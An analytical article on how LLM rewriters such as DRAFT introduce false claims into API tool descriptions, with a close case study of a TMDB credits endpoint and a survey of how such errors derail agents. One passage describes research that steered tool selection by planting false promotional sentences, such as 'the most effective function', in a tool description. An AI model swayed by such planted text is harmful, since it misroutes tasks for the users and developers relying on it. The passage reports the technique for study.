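# Whether API documentation rewritten by language models stays true to the API, and how its errors cause tool-use failures

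## Tool descriptions, and what makes one faithful

A language model on its own produces text. To look up a price, search a database or cancel an order, it needs other software, which it reaches through an application programming interface (API), the set of calls a program accepts from outside. Developers give the model a list of tools, each of which wraps one or more API calls. An agent is a model that works on a task by choosing tools, calling them, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Before calling a tool, an agent gets most of its information about it from the tool description, the natural-language text about what the tool does and how to use it.

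People wrote most tool descriptions, but language models increasingly rewrite them to make them easier for agents to use. A rewritten description may be clearer than the original and still be wrong about the API.

### How an agent calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification uses a weather tool as its example. The tool has a name, `get_weather`, a one-line description, "Get current weather information for a location", and an input schema, which is the machine-readable list of its parameters and their types. The schema has a single required parameter, a string called `location`, with the note "City name or zip code". Such notes sit inside the schema, but they are natural language and are as much a part of the tool description as the one-line description is.

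Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The application sends the model the question and the definitions of all the available tools. The model picks `get_weather`, fills in "New York" as the location and returns a structured request. The application, not the model, then makes the call and sends back the response (72°F, partly cloudy), and the model either answers the user or requests another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes this cycle in five steps.

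Longer tasks chain calls together. In another of the specification's examples, a shopping tool called `create_basket` returns a `basket_id`, which the model has to pass to `add_item` as an argument. To plan this sequence before making any call, the model has to know that `create_basket` returns the identifier and that `add_item` takes it.

Normally the agent cannot see a tool's code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model Claude "never receives your implementation", only the schema the developer provided and the result the developer's code returned. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, represent a tool as ⟨name, desc, schema, impl⟩, where impl is the implementation, and the model must choose and call tools using only ⟨name, desc, schema⟩.

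Many descriptions now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic proposed for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server, which anyone can publish, offers tools. A client in the agent's application fetches the list of tools, gives the model their definitions and forwards the model's calls to the server.

An MCP server may add an output schema, which lists the fields of the response and their types. If it does, its structured results must conform to the schema, and clients should validate them. But as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool's description is accurate, complete or current. Because the output schema is optional, the description is often an agent's only advance information about what a tool returns. Some facts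 also don't fit in a schema. For example, the specification advises the developer of a basket server to state the retention period in the description, as in "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". If the server actually deletes baskets after one hour, schema validation will not catch the error.

### Why models rewrite descriptions

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) observes that descriptions written for developers tolerate ambiguity, leave constraints implicit and assume background knowledge. A developer can resolve a vague sentence by experimenting or asking a colleague, but an agent in the middle of a task has only the text and what it can learn from failed calls.

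A developer couldn't work from some of these descriptions either. *From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a trial-and-error rewriting method called DRAFT, reproduces several from ToolBench, a large collection of real-world APIs. An image tool named `GetSearchImage` had a blank description. The description of a tool named `il` was "Turkish plates. 1 to 81". The description of a QR code generator was a long paragraph on what QR codes are and how they can be used for concerts and coupons. The description of SQUAKE was an advertisement for carbon-emission calculations, and the call shown in the paper returned only "I'm a teapot", the text of a joke HTTP status code.

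A description can also look adequate but be ambiguous. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, describe a Yahoo Finance tool for historical share prices. Its description said to use either a `period` parameter or "start and end", but didn't properly name the start and end parameters or give a date format. When asked about a particular month, a model falls back on `period` and fetches years of data. The same agent requests a narrow date range when it uses a forked version of the server that spells out `start_date`, `end_date` and the format yyyy-mm-dd.

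A tool description can also become inaccurate when the code changes and nobody updates it. Shi and colleagues list stale documentation and feature drift among the ordinary causes of mismatch. MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, but if a tool's behaviour changes and its description doesn't, the list stays the same.

Correcting all this by hand takes time and a good deal of experience with each tool, so Qu and colleagues argue for automating it with a rewriter, a language model that produces a new tool description from an old one. Some rewriters call the tool first. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an agent that takes a flawed MCP tool, tries to use it dozens of times and then rewrites the description so that later agents avoid the same failures. Others work from the old text and the schema alone, which is cheaper and, as Guo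 and colleagues note, may be the only option where test calls would be unsafe or would expose private data.

### What faithfulness is

A claim is one checkable statement within a description. "The response contains a field named `basket_id`" is a claim, and so is the statement about the 24-hour expiry. "A versatile tool" is not a claim because it can't be checked. A tool description is faithful if all its claims are true of the API's actual behaviour under the conditions the description states.

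We can write each claim in a tool description *D* as a pair (*k*, *p*), where *k* is a condition on the call and *p* is a property of the outcome, meaning the response and any side effects. *D* is faithful when, for every (*k*, *p*) in *D*, every call that meets *k* has an outcome with property *p*. A claim with no stated condition therefore covers every call, including the ones that fail. Evidence about a claim must come from a live response, which is what the real API returns to an actual call, rather than from a simulated or remembered answer.

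A faithful description matches the API, even where the old description doesn't. Guo and colleagues give the example of a tool for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable an address is. The tool's old description was "Get Walk Score", and the note on its `format` parameter had been copied verbatim from an unrelated movie API: "Type of result to return: (movie, series, episode)". A rewriter told to improve the wording and preserve the meaning might produce "Set `format` to movie, series or episode to choose the type of result." This sentence is clearer, but it is false because it repeats the old note's error. A check that compared the two texts would pass it, and would flag a correct replacement as a deviation.

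Completeness is a separate matter again. A complete description covers everything an agent needs, such as parameters, return values, errors and side effects. A faithful one may leave out nearly all of it. By the definition above, the blank description of `GetSearchImage` is perfectly faithful, since it contains no claims at all. Shi and colleagues illustrate their categories with an imaginary file-search tool, and the same cases sort well by truth and completeness:

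| Description | What the code does | Claims true? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only | No | Nothing omitted |
| "Search local files by name" | Searches local and cloud files | Yes, read literally | No |
| "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and uploads the query to a remote server | Yes | No |
| "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file | No | No |
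| "Process local files" | Searches local files by name | Yes, but nearly empty | No |

The second row is borderline because a reader could easily take "local files" to mean "only local files", which would make the sentence false. If a rewriter adds the word "only", the omission becomes a clearly false claim. Rewriters often add such exclusions because they help an agent choose between similar tools.

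Shi and colleagues use a different criterion, counting a tool as inconsistent if Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim. Φ is the tool's functionality and Ψ is its effects on the surrounding system, while "claim" marks what the description conveys and "act" marks what the code does. A tool with undisclosed functions or effects is therefore inconsistent in their sense, even if its description is faithful. They report a mismatch in about a tenth of the tools they examined, a figure that includes omissions as well as falsehoods.

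Developers usually measure how useful a description is to an agent, which is also the quality most easily mistaken for truth. Hasan and colleagues explain that the two get confused because a tool description is both a specification of the tool's behaviour and a prompt that steers the model. Only the specification can be true or false, since a prompt just works well or badly. The description "Turkish plates. 1 to 81" may be true, but it gives an agent little help. A false description can also still lead to a right answer. Suppose a server accepts requests for up to 100 results, but its description gives the limit as 50. An agent that believes the description makes twice as many calls and still reaches the right answer, so a test that scores only answers doesn't detect the error.

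Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes how the company measures usefulness. Engineers run agents on evaluation tasks, paste the transcripts into the coding agent Claude Code, let it revise the tools, and judge the revision by performance on tasks held out from the process. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. Both are sensible tests and will expose many false claims, but they miss any that no test task touches. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat accuracy, which they define as consistency with the implementation, as a separate standard from completeness, conciseness and a clear statement of purpose. They also warn that repairs to a description must match the server's behaviour and not overstate it.

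### Three ways a rewrite goes wrong

A rewriter can invent claims, and the risk is plainest when it makes no calls to the tool. For the Walk Score tool, the rewriter that Guo and colleagues trained dropped the movie text and added new constraints: latitude must lie between −90 and 90, `bike` and `transit` accept only the exact string "1", and `format` must be "json" or empty. It inferred all of these from the schema and from patterns it had learned on other tools. The latitude limit is a safer guess than the `bike` rule because latitudes always run from −90 to 90, but whether the server rejects a value of 95 still depends on the server, as does whether `bike` accepts "1" and refuses "true". The claims may all be correct, but an agent reading the description can't tell an inferred limit from an observed one.

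A rewriter can also keep an old error. It makes false sentences as fluent as true ones, and readers can't tell which sentences someone tested and which were carried over from the previous version. Relying on the schema doesn't solve this, because schemas contain errors too. When Guo and colleagues prepared StableToolBench, a benchmark of API tasks, they found schemas that lacked required parameters, included unsupported ones or gave the wrong types, and they had to call the tools to find out what the servers required. A rewriter that trusted those schemas would have copied their mistakes into the descriptions.

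Calling the tool brings a different danger, that the model will turn one observation into a general rule. A single live response can refute a claim about all calls but can't establish one. Qu and colleagues print the "I'm a teapot" response beside a rewritten SQUAKE description, which says the tool checks the health of a system and "may occasionally return unexpected or humorous responses". "Occasionally" is a claim about frequency, but the joke is the only response printed with it. The rewritten QR code description warns of connection timeouts and recommends retries, presumably because a trial call had timed out. Qu and colleagues offer both descriptions as improvements, and compared with an advertisement and a lecture on coupons they probably are. But one timeout is weak evidence about how an API generally behaves.

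Generalising goes wrong most easily between successful and failed calls, because an API often returns different fields for each. The MCP specification has a second weather tool whose output schema requires a temperature, a description of conditions and a humidity figure. "The response contains a temperature" is true of its successful responses, but a failed call, in the form the specification illustrates, returns an error message and a field `isError` set to true, with no temperature. The opposite mistake also happens. Some APIs include a success flag, a true-or-false field that shows whether the call worked, only in their error responses. A rewriter whose latest trial call failed may then write that the response includes a success flag. One of DRAFT's descriptions came to include that claim in this way, and it was true of every failed call on record but false of the successful one. The sentence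 already had the words "if unsuccessful", but they came after the flag and applied only to the status code and message. The claim would have fit every response on record if those words had come before the flag.

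## Five rounds of DRAFT on one film-database endpoint

The success-flag claim appeared while DRAFT was rewriting the description of a tool that looks up television credits. Qu and colleagues printed all five rounds for this tool, with each call, its response and the text that followed, so a reader can trace all but a few sentences of the description to a response.

The tool, `GET_person_person_id_tv_credits`, is part of the API of The Movie Database (TMDB), a user-edited film and television database. It takes a person's ID and returns the shows that person acted in or worked on. Qu and colleagues took it from RestBench, a benchmark with 54 film tools and 40 music tools. The original description had two sentences. One was "Get the TV show credits for a person." The other linked to a "credit method" in TMDB's documentation for extra details.

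### How a round works

DRAFT works on a tool in rounds, each built around a single call to that tool. An explorer, an analyzer and a rewriter take turns. In the main experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fills all three roles.

The explorer invents a request that a user might make and extracts the parameters for a call from it. Its instructions are to word the request naturally, leave out the API's name, and include specific values, such as an exact road and district where a tool needs an address. For IDs and usernames, the instructions are to use the default values in the documentation, because the model has no information about which ones exist. The prompt also allows the explorer to focus on requests that one call can answer. DRAFT then calls the real service, which is why the code that Qu and colleagues released needs a TMDB key.

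The analyzer receives the current description, the invented request, the parameters and the response. It is prompted to check whether the description matches the response, covers enough, and is concise and free of irrelevant material, and it writes suggestions in ordinary language. The rewriter receives the same material plus the suggestions, and produces a new description and a direction for the next exploration.

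Written out for round *i*, the procedure is:

*e*ᵢ = Explorer(*t*ᵢ₋₁, *d*ᵢ₋₁, *H*ᵢ)

*s*ᵢ = Analyzer(*t*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ)

(*d*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ) = Rewriter(*t*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ)

Here *t* is the description, *d* the direction for exploring, *e* the invented request with its parameters, *r* the response and *s* the suggestions. *H*ᵢ holds the earlier requests and their responses, and only the explorer receives it. *T*ᵢ holds the earlier versions of the description. By these definitions, the analyzer and the rewriter receive one response at a time, and information from earlier responses reaches them only through the descriptions. The printed prompts are less clear, because their slot for "explored examples" is plural and might hold earlier responses too. However, the later rounds read as if the models had used only the latest response.

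To limit repetition, DRAFT also turns each request the explorer invents into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the request's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier requests. If the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.9, the explorer has to discard the request, work out why it overlapped and write another. The loop runs for at most five rounds and stops earlier if two successive descriptions are similar enough.

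### Two rounds without an ID

In round 1 the explorer's imaginary user asked about the TV shows that "actor John Doe" had been part of. The explorer supplied no parameters. As printed, the call went to an address ending in `/person/{person_id}/tv_credits`, with the placeholder not replaced by a number. TMDB returned an error with three fields: `success` was false, `status_code` was 6, and `status_message` was "Invalid id: The pre-requisite id is invalid or not found."

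The explorer's prompt may have caused this. It included an instruction to take IDs from the documentation's defaults, but this documentation had none.

The analyzer recommended adding that the tool requires a valid `person_id` and that an invalid or non-existent one produces an error message. The rewriter added both points, which are true, useful and missing from the original description. For the next round, the rewriter proposed looking at the response to a valid ID and finding out how to get a given actor's ID.

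The explorer did neither. In round 2 its user asked about "actress Jane Smith", but the explorer made the same call, with the same unfilled placeholder, and got the same error. The similarity check evidently let the new request through, because it compares the wording of requests and the wording had changed. Qu and colleagues argue that without their diversity strategy the loop might keep meeting similar situations and never find a valid ID. That may be so, but here the strategy allowed an exact repeat, which comparing the calls themselves would have caught.

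The description still grew. It now mentioned the error's status code and status message, which round 1 had already shown, and included a new sentence, "The tool does not require any additional parameters." Neither the analyzer nor the rewriter had any evidence for this, because no call had yet succeeded, with or without additional parameters, but the guess was worded as flatly as the sentences around it.

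### One crew credit

In round 3 the imaginary user asked for the credits of "the person with ID 12345". Few real users would phrase a request that way, but the ID worked. It seems to be a stock number for the model, since the explorer uses it again in another of Qu and colleagues' examples, for the tool that returns a person's biography.

The response had an empty `cast` list and a `crew` list with one entry, for directing one episode of *Knight Rider*. The entry had eighteen fields, including the show's name, overview, popularity and first air date, the person's department and job, and an `episode_count` of 1.

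From this the rewriter produced a much fuller description, which now described a `cast` list and a `crew` list. For "each credit" it listed "details such as" the show's name, overview, popularity and first air date, as well as what the person did on the show, with Director as the example. For the crew category it listed "additional information like department, job, and episode count". It kept the sentences about valid IDs, errors, additional parameters and the credit method, but the sentence on errors no longer included the status code and status message.

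The description's claim about "each credit" covers cast credits, but DRAFT had never received one. The rewriter's output includes this caveat only in its direction for the next round, which recommends investigating the structure of the `cast` list, "as the current exploration focused on the 'crew' category". Only the explorer received this direction. An agent that later uses the tool reads the description, which makes the claim without the caveat.

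The round 3 text is DRAFT's final description of this tool, and Qu and colleagues reprint it word for word among their examples of finished descriptions. They ran the loop past its stopping point, into rounds 4 and 5, to show why it needs one. The success flag, which took two forms in those later rounds, was therefore never part of the description DRAFT delivered.

### The flag appears, then disappears

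The round 4 request was for any crew roles held by person 99999. TMDB had no such person and returned another error, with `success` false, `status_code` 34 and the message "The resource you requested could not be found." According to the last sentence of the new description, the response "will include a 'success' flag" and, if unsuccessful, a status code and a status message.

The errors in rounds 1 and 2 had contained the same flag, but the documentation didn't mention it. The only successful response so far, the *Knight Rider* one, had no flag. If the analyzer in round 4 worked from the latest response and the existing text, as the equations describe, neither contradicted the new sentence. The text introduced its list of fields in a successful response with "such as", which allows for others. Many APIs return `success: true` when a call works, so a model filling the gap based on other APIs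 would probably guess the same.

In round 5 the explorer tried ID 24680 and asked for credits in both cast and crew roles. This person had been sound recordist on four episodes of *Jesus of Nazareth*, and the `cast` list was empty again. The analyzer noticed that the response didn't match the description's claim about the flag, and wrote that the response "does not include a 'success' flag" and provides the cast and crew lists directly. The rewriter adopted this correction, which fixed the description for successful calls but made it wrong about failed ones, whose responses do include the flag.

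DRAFT wrote in round 4 that every call returns a `success` flag, and in round 5 that no call does. The five responses support two narrower claims, that the flag is present when a call fails and absent when it succeeds. A correct sentence would have been only slightly longer than the wrong ones: "A failed call returns `success: false` with a status code and message; a successful call returns `cast` and `crew` lists and no `success` field." DRAFT had received both kinds of response by the end of round 3, but it had no step that compared them.

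Splitting the work between an analyzer and a rewriter gave less protection against errors than it might seem to. The analyzer is supposed to make suggestions, but from round 2 onwards it returned a nearly complete draft of the description. In round 4 the rewriter changed "The API" to "This API" at the start and copied the rest. In round 5 it also removed "Note that" from the sentence about the flag. So both false sentences came from the analyzer, which is supposed to compare the text with the response. The rewriter had the same response and passed them on.

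Qu and colleagues' only comment on these two rounds is that the description gets longer and takes in redundant information that may hinder a model's use of the tool. They don't mention that the sentence about the flag is false in round 4, or that its replacement is false too. Readers can easily spot redundancy in the description itself, but they can find this error only by checking the description against the responses from several rounds.

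Even the correct sentence may not always have been true. Posts on TMDB's support forum show the same `success` flag in errors from other tools, with code 6 in a thread by BYIRINGIRO.E and code 34 in one by samirmodi88. But a code 6 error quoted on the same forum by Semantic (2014) had only a status code and a status message, so TMDB seems to have added the flag later. A description written in early 2014 saying that errors contain a `success` field would have been false then and would have become true without anybody editing it.

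### The rest of the description

The remaining sentences are in the finished description, so in that respect they matter more. TMDB's own specification for version 3 of its API is a good standard to check them against, and Docs.rs' *tmdb_client 0.2.0*, a client library for Rust, includes a copy. The copy's entry for this tool has the same two sentences that DRAFT started from, including the same string of characters in the link, so DRAFT's starting text evidently came from this documentation.

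The specification lists one parameter for the call besides the person's ID, an optional `language` setting. TMDB's current reference pages for the two neighbouring tools, *Combined Credits* and *Movie Credits*, also list a required ID and one query parameter that defaults to en-US. Capozio's *Retrieve person TV credits*, the manual page of a client for the R programming language, lists `language` as optional too. So the statement that the tool "does not require any additional parameters" is literally true, provided the application adds the API key itself. The guess in round 2 was right, and rounds 3 and 5 confirmed it.

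But a reader could easily take the sentence to mean, wrongly, that the tool accepts no other parameters. Suppose a user wants the overviews of an actor's shows in French. An agent that reads the sentence this way will fetch the English text and translate it, even though TMDB may already have a French version. DRAFT was unlikely to discover the problem, because the description gave the explorer no reason to try a parameter it didn't mention.

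The description includes an instruction to make sure that the `person_id` is "correctly formatted" but doesn't give the format. Person IDs are integers in TMDB's specification, though TMDB's reference pages list the ID as a 32-bit integer for movie credits and a string for combined credits. All three IDs that DRAFT sent were whole numbers, so "an integer, such as 12345" would have been safe and more helpful.

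The specification includes a sample response with both the cast and crew lists filled. The same person appears in the cast of *Community* as the character Devon and in the crew of *Breaking Bad* as executive producer, writer and director. The sample shows what a cast credit looks like, which five rounds of calls didn't reveal.

The specification is also incomplete. The copy on Docs.rs omits `overview` and `popularity` from its schemas for cast and crew credits, but the crew credits that DRAFT received had both fields. The best evidence for cast credits is one that an app developer, Casey, posted in full on the TMDB forum. It is for a guest appearance by the actor Awkwafina on *The Drew Barrymore Show*, and Casey fetched it by adding TV credits to a request for the actor's details.

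| Field | DRAFT's finished description | Crew credits DRAFT received | Cast credit from Casey |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `first_air_date`, `overview`, `popularity` | In every credit | Present | Present |
| `department`, `job` | Additional information for crew | Present | Absent |
| `episode_count` | Additional information for crew | Present | Present |
| `character` | No mention | Absent | Present |
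| `credit_id` | No mention | Present | Present |

The generalisation from crew to cast mostly held, since a cast credit does have the show's name, overview, popularity and first air date. But the description calls `episode_count` additional information for crew, which wrongly implies that cast credits lack it. An agent looking for the number of episodes an actor appeared in might conclude that this tool doesn't return it. The description also says, more vaguely, that each credit includes the person's role, but no field has that name. The role is in `job` for crew and `character` for cast. The description never mentions `character`, although somebody asking about an actor would most likely want that field.

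The explorer began with an actor and an actress, but DRAFT received records for only two people, a director and a sound recordist. Because the ID numbers were invented, whose records came back was a matter of luck. TMDB's specification includes a search for people by name that returns their IDs, so one search for a well-known actor would have solved the problem. But a search followed by a credits lookup takes two calls, and the explorer's prompt steers it towards requests that need one.

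The description correctly attaches the first air date to the show rather than to the person's appearance, a distinction that is easy to miss. Awkwafina's credit is dated 14 September 2020, when the programme began, but she appeared a year later. Casey's users kept reporting such dates as bugs, and both Casey's app and TMDB's website placed Ryan Reynolds, born in 1976, on the *Today* show in 1952. TMDB eventually added a `first_credit_air_date` field to this endpoint, but neither of DRAFT's successful responses contains it. The finished description is still true after the change, because "details such as" doesn't imply a full list, but it leaves out the field with the date users wanted.

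Every version from round 1 to round 5 keeps the original's statement that a "credit method" offers additional details but drops the link. The statement is true. TMDB (2013) announced the method on the same day as the television credits, and the specification lists it as `/credit/{credit_id}`. Capozio, in *person_combined_credits*, explains that a programmer passes it the `credit_id` from a credit and gets back the season or episode that the credit refers to.

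An agent reading DRAFT's version doesn't learn which tool the "credit method" is, what the tool takes as input, or that the input is in the response it has just received. Losing the link probably did little harm, since it was an internal web-page reference that an agent couldn't have followed from a tool description. But the rewriter put nothing in its place, although the *Knight Rider* response contained a `credit_id`. Here again the method needs two calls in a row, so a loop of single calls had little chance of testing the sentence, and it passed through all five rounds untested.

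A test call would have helped, but one call might not have been enough. In another thread, Casey passed the credit method the `credit_id` of an actor with 18 episodes of *Burn Notice*. The response had a full season of 18 episodes in one field and a list with only one episode in another. TMDB traced the discrepancy to an editing bug and corrected the record by hand. The bug had let someone enter the actor as both a regular and a guest in the same season. A rewriter that tested the method with this actor could have written a general rule about the tool based on an error in one database entry.

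### A timeout and a teapot

Qu and colleagues print only the beginning and end of DRAFT's work on the QR code generator and on SQUAKE, so the calls in between have to be inferred. The first of the three sentences in the rewritten QR code description keeps the old text's list of uses (contact information, links, payments, events and coupons). The other two contain a warning about timeouts, the exact error ("Connection timed out"), advice to retry and a suggestion to contact the API provider. The description doesn't name the parameter for the content to encode or give the format of the returned image, which suggests that DRAFT never got a successful response from this tool.

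The warning is hard to call false, because any service on a network can have "potential connectivity issues." For the same reason, it gives an agent no information about this particular service. But it can mislead an agent choosing between two QR code tools. The agent might avoid the one with the warning, even though the other could be just as slow and the timeout may have been caused by DRAFT's own connection at the time.

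Unlike the calls that timed out, the failed calls to TMDB returned a response from the server, which reflected a rule of the API that the call needs a valid ID. DRAFT's prompts don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. The analyzer has to consider whether the description is consistent with the results, and if the only result is a timeout, mentioning timeouts makes the description consistent. The rewriter's instruction to keep to the API's functionality and omit irrelevant details should have kept the timeout warning out, but it didn't. An explicit option to discard a result as uninformative might have worked better.

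SQUAKE is harder to judge. After the "I'm a teapot" response, DRAFT replaced the carbon-emissions advertisement with a description of a system health check. Qu and colleagues class the old description as inaccurate because it didn't match the result, and present the new one as the correction. They print the new description under the name `il`, which belongs to the Turkish number plate tool, presumably because of a copying error.

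Whether the new description is a repair depends on which SQUAKE endpoint DRAFT called, and Qu and colleagues don't name it. A service like this can have one endpoint that calculates emissions and another that only reports whether the server is running. If DRAFT called the second, "checks the health status" is a fair summary and the advertisement was the wrong text for the tool. The teapot status may then be a programmer's joke, since any reply would show that the server is running. If DRAFT called an endpoint that calculates emissions, the new description is false. Some servers return the teapot status to reject automated requests, and if that happened here, the rewriter mistook a refusal for the tool's purpose.

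The wording slightly supports the first possibility. Neither the old description nor the words "I'm a teapot" would suggest a health check to a model, so the idea probably came from something else in the prompt, such as the endpoint's name. This is a guess, because Qu and colleagues didn't print the prompt. An agent looking for a carbon calculator would no longer recognise SQUAKE from the new description, which is a serious loss unless the endpoint really is a health check.

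## How a wrong sentence becomes a failed task

Neither of DRAFT's false sentences about the `success` flag reached its finished description, so no agent had to work with them. A false sentence does no damage until an agent acts on it, which can happen when the agent chooses a tool, fills in the arguments, interprets the response, or passes a value from the response to the next call. *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools* (2025), which classifies the mistakes agents make with web APIs, has similar categories for wrong tools, wrong inputs and misread outputs.

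Some of these mistakes produce an error message, so the agent can try again. Others are silent failures, which produce a wrong outcome without an error message.

### Choosing the wrong tool

When several tools look suitable, an agent chooses between them mostly by their descriptions. The imaginary file-search tool's description covers "local and cloud files", but its code searches only local ones. An agent looking for a cloud file calls it, gets an empty list and tells the user that the file doesn't exist. A false description can also keep agents from choosing a tool they need, as DRAFT's rewrite may have done with SQUAKE.

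Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* that a few words in a tool's description can greatly change how often a model chooses it. They took 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark for tool calls, each with one tool that could answer it. They added an exact copy of that tool, edited the copy's description and recorded which of the two the model called with correct arguments. They ran every request with the tools in both orders because order also has a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

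One of the edits added a single sentence that called the copy "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The reasoning model o4-mini used the copy in 87.2% and the original in none. A combination of edits, including a usage example and claims that the tool was actively maintained and had over 100,000 users, raised GPT-4.1's ratio of correct copy calls to correct original calls from about 7:1 to about 12:1.

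The test used false statements, since a tool can't be more effective than its exact copy, and the claims about users and maintenance were also baseless. But it measured which tool GPT-4.1 chose, not whether a wrong choice made the task fail. Either tool could do the job, so GPT-4.1 answered about as many requests correctly as before. If the tools had differed, the same sentence could have sent most requests to the worse one. A rewriter that works on one tool at a time has no evidence for such comparisons.

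Even a true sentence can lead an agent to call the wrong tool. *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 tools, each with one deliberate defect in its description, usually a missing rule. A rewriter repaired the description of a document search tool by adding, correctly, that the user must be entitled to the region they search. When other tools were also available, some agents given that document search task called a neighbouring tool, `capability_probe`, apparently because of the new wording about permissions. These calls made up 27 of 1,612 across four sets of runs. With the original or hand-written descriptions, Huang counted no calls to a wrong tool in 2,064 sessions.

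### Sending wrong arguments, or avoiding valid ones

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly comparing false text with missing text. For each of four models, they collected 600 runs with correct arguments. They then changed the tool documentation one thing at a time, reran the tasks and compared the new arguments with the old. They removed the descriptions of required parameters, replaced parameter descriptions with ones from unrelated tools, or changed the declared types. A fourth version only reordered the descriptions, so every sentence stayed true. The table gives the share of runs in which an argument's value no longer fitted the task.

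| Model | Order changed | Descriptions removed | Descriptions false | Types false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.7% | 19.0% | 27.8% | 46.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 13.8% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 9.8% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 14.2% |

The reordering column is a rough guide to how often arguments change for no good reason. Removing descriptions changed arguments no more often than reordering did for any model, while false descriptions changed them more often for all four. Removal instead led agents to leave out arguments more often. ToolLLaMA did so in 22.2% of runs without descriptions and 6.7% with false ones, and two of the other three models showed the same pattern less strongly. An API will usually return an error if a required argument is missing, but it may accept a wrong value.

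The comparison isn't quite even, because only required parameters were removed. A description from an unrelated tool is also a cruder error than a rewriter would normally make, and the scoring compares arguments with earlier ones instead of testing whether the server accepts them. The models are all at least two years old, and false types already affected Qwen2.5-Plus much less than the others.

Missing descriptions alone do surprisingly little harm. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 212 ToolBench tasks with four levels of documentation: complete, without parameter descriptions, without descriptions of what the tool does, and with no descriptions. Removing all descriptions lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 64.9% to 62.4%. The largest drop among the nine models was 6.3 percentage points, for a small open model. Eight of the nine did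 worse without parameter descriptions than without descriptions of the tool's function, presumably because a tool's name often indicates its purpose but seldom details such as the date format it requires.

The experiments did not deliberately test false statements. However, GPT-4 wrote the "complete" documentation, so the starting point was already a machine rewrite. Any false claims in it would have lowered the score with full documentation and made the loss from removing documentation look smaller.

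Public benchmarks also contain false instructions that nobody planted. In BFCL, a music search declares its `year` parameter as an integer, but according to the description, the caller should enter the word "dontcare" for songs from any year. A typed interface rejects that value. The caller can omit the year instead, but the description doesn't mention this. Huang examined 121 BFCL requests that two OpenAI models from 2026 both got wrong. The most common cause, found in 50 of them, was a description that called for a special value the declared type forbids.

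A false claim can also keep an agent from sending an argument that would have worked. Misreading DRAFT's sentence about additional parameters could likewise lead an agent to leave out `language`. Often the agent only has to do some extra work. But if the task can't be done without the argument, it fails, because the agent tells the user that the tool can't do it. The server can't correct the agent because it never receives the call that would have disproved the claim.

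### Misreading the response

TMDB's response for person 12345 had an empty `cast` list, a `crew` list with the *Knight Rider* credit, and no flag. Suppose that an agent has DRAFT's round 4 description, according to which every response includes a `success` flag. It writes a short Python program to count the person's credits:

```python
response = get_tv_credits(person_id=12345)
if response.get("success"):
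    credits = response["cast"] + response["crew"]
else:
    credits = []
print(len(credits), "credits found")
```

If the response has no field named `success`, `response.get("success")` returns `None`, which Python treats as false in an `if` test. The program then takes the `else` branch and prints "0 credits found", so the agent reports that this person has no television credits. The answer is wrong even though the call worked and the program ran without an error.

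The round 5 description makes the opposite false claim, that responses don't include the flag. An agent relying on it has no reason to check for one:

```python
response = get_tv_credits(person_id=99999)
credits = response.get("cast", []) + response.get("crew", [])
print(len(credits), "credits found")
```

TMDB has no person 99999, so it returns an error with `success: false` and neither list. The program substitutes an empty list for each and again prints "0 credits found". This time the ID was wrong, and the agent should have looked for the right one. Both false descriptions lead to the same answer, so a user who sees only that answer can't tell which error occurred, or whether the person really has no credits.

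A program that follows the correct description handles both responses:

```python
if response.get("success") is False:
    raise LookupError(response["status_message"])
credits = response["cast"] + response["crew"]
```

The first program reads the field with `.get`, which programmers often use to keep a missing field from crashing a program. Here it hides the only sign that the description is wrong. If the agent had written `response["success"]` instead, Python would have stopped with an error, and the agent would have had a reason to look at the response, where the *Knight Rider* credit is easy to see.

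An agent that reads the response directly, rather than through a program, is probably harder to mislead. Xiong, Huang and colleagues replaced the field names in tool responses with labels such as "Object_1". The share of runs with off-task argument values was within about three percentage points of the share when they changed only the capitalization style of the names. So the models could usually work out what a value was without its name. But an agent that has to check 200 people will probably write a loop and look only at the totals.

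### Passing the error to the next call

When calls depend on each other, a false claim about one tool can cause an error in another. Suppose the description of `create_basket` gives the returned field's name as `id`, when it is really `basket_id`. A program that reads `id` gets an empty value and passes it to `add_item`. If `add_item` rejects it, the agent gets an error from a tool whose description was correct, and may waste several attempts repairing the wrong call.

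A value that is wrong but well formed is worse, because the next tool will accept it. If a description called `first_air_date` the date of the actor's appearance, an agent that was asked what else was in the news when Awkwafina appeared on *The Drew Barrymore Show* would send the programme's start date to a news search. The search would return news from the wrong year without raising an error.

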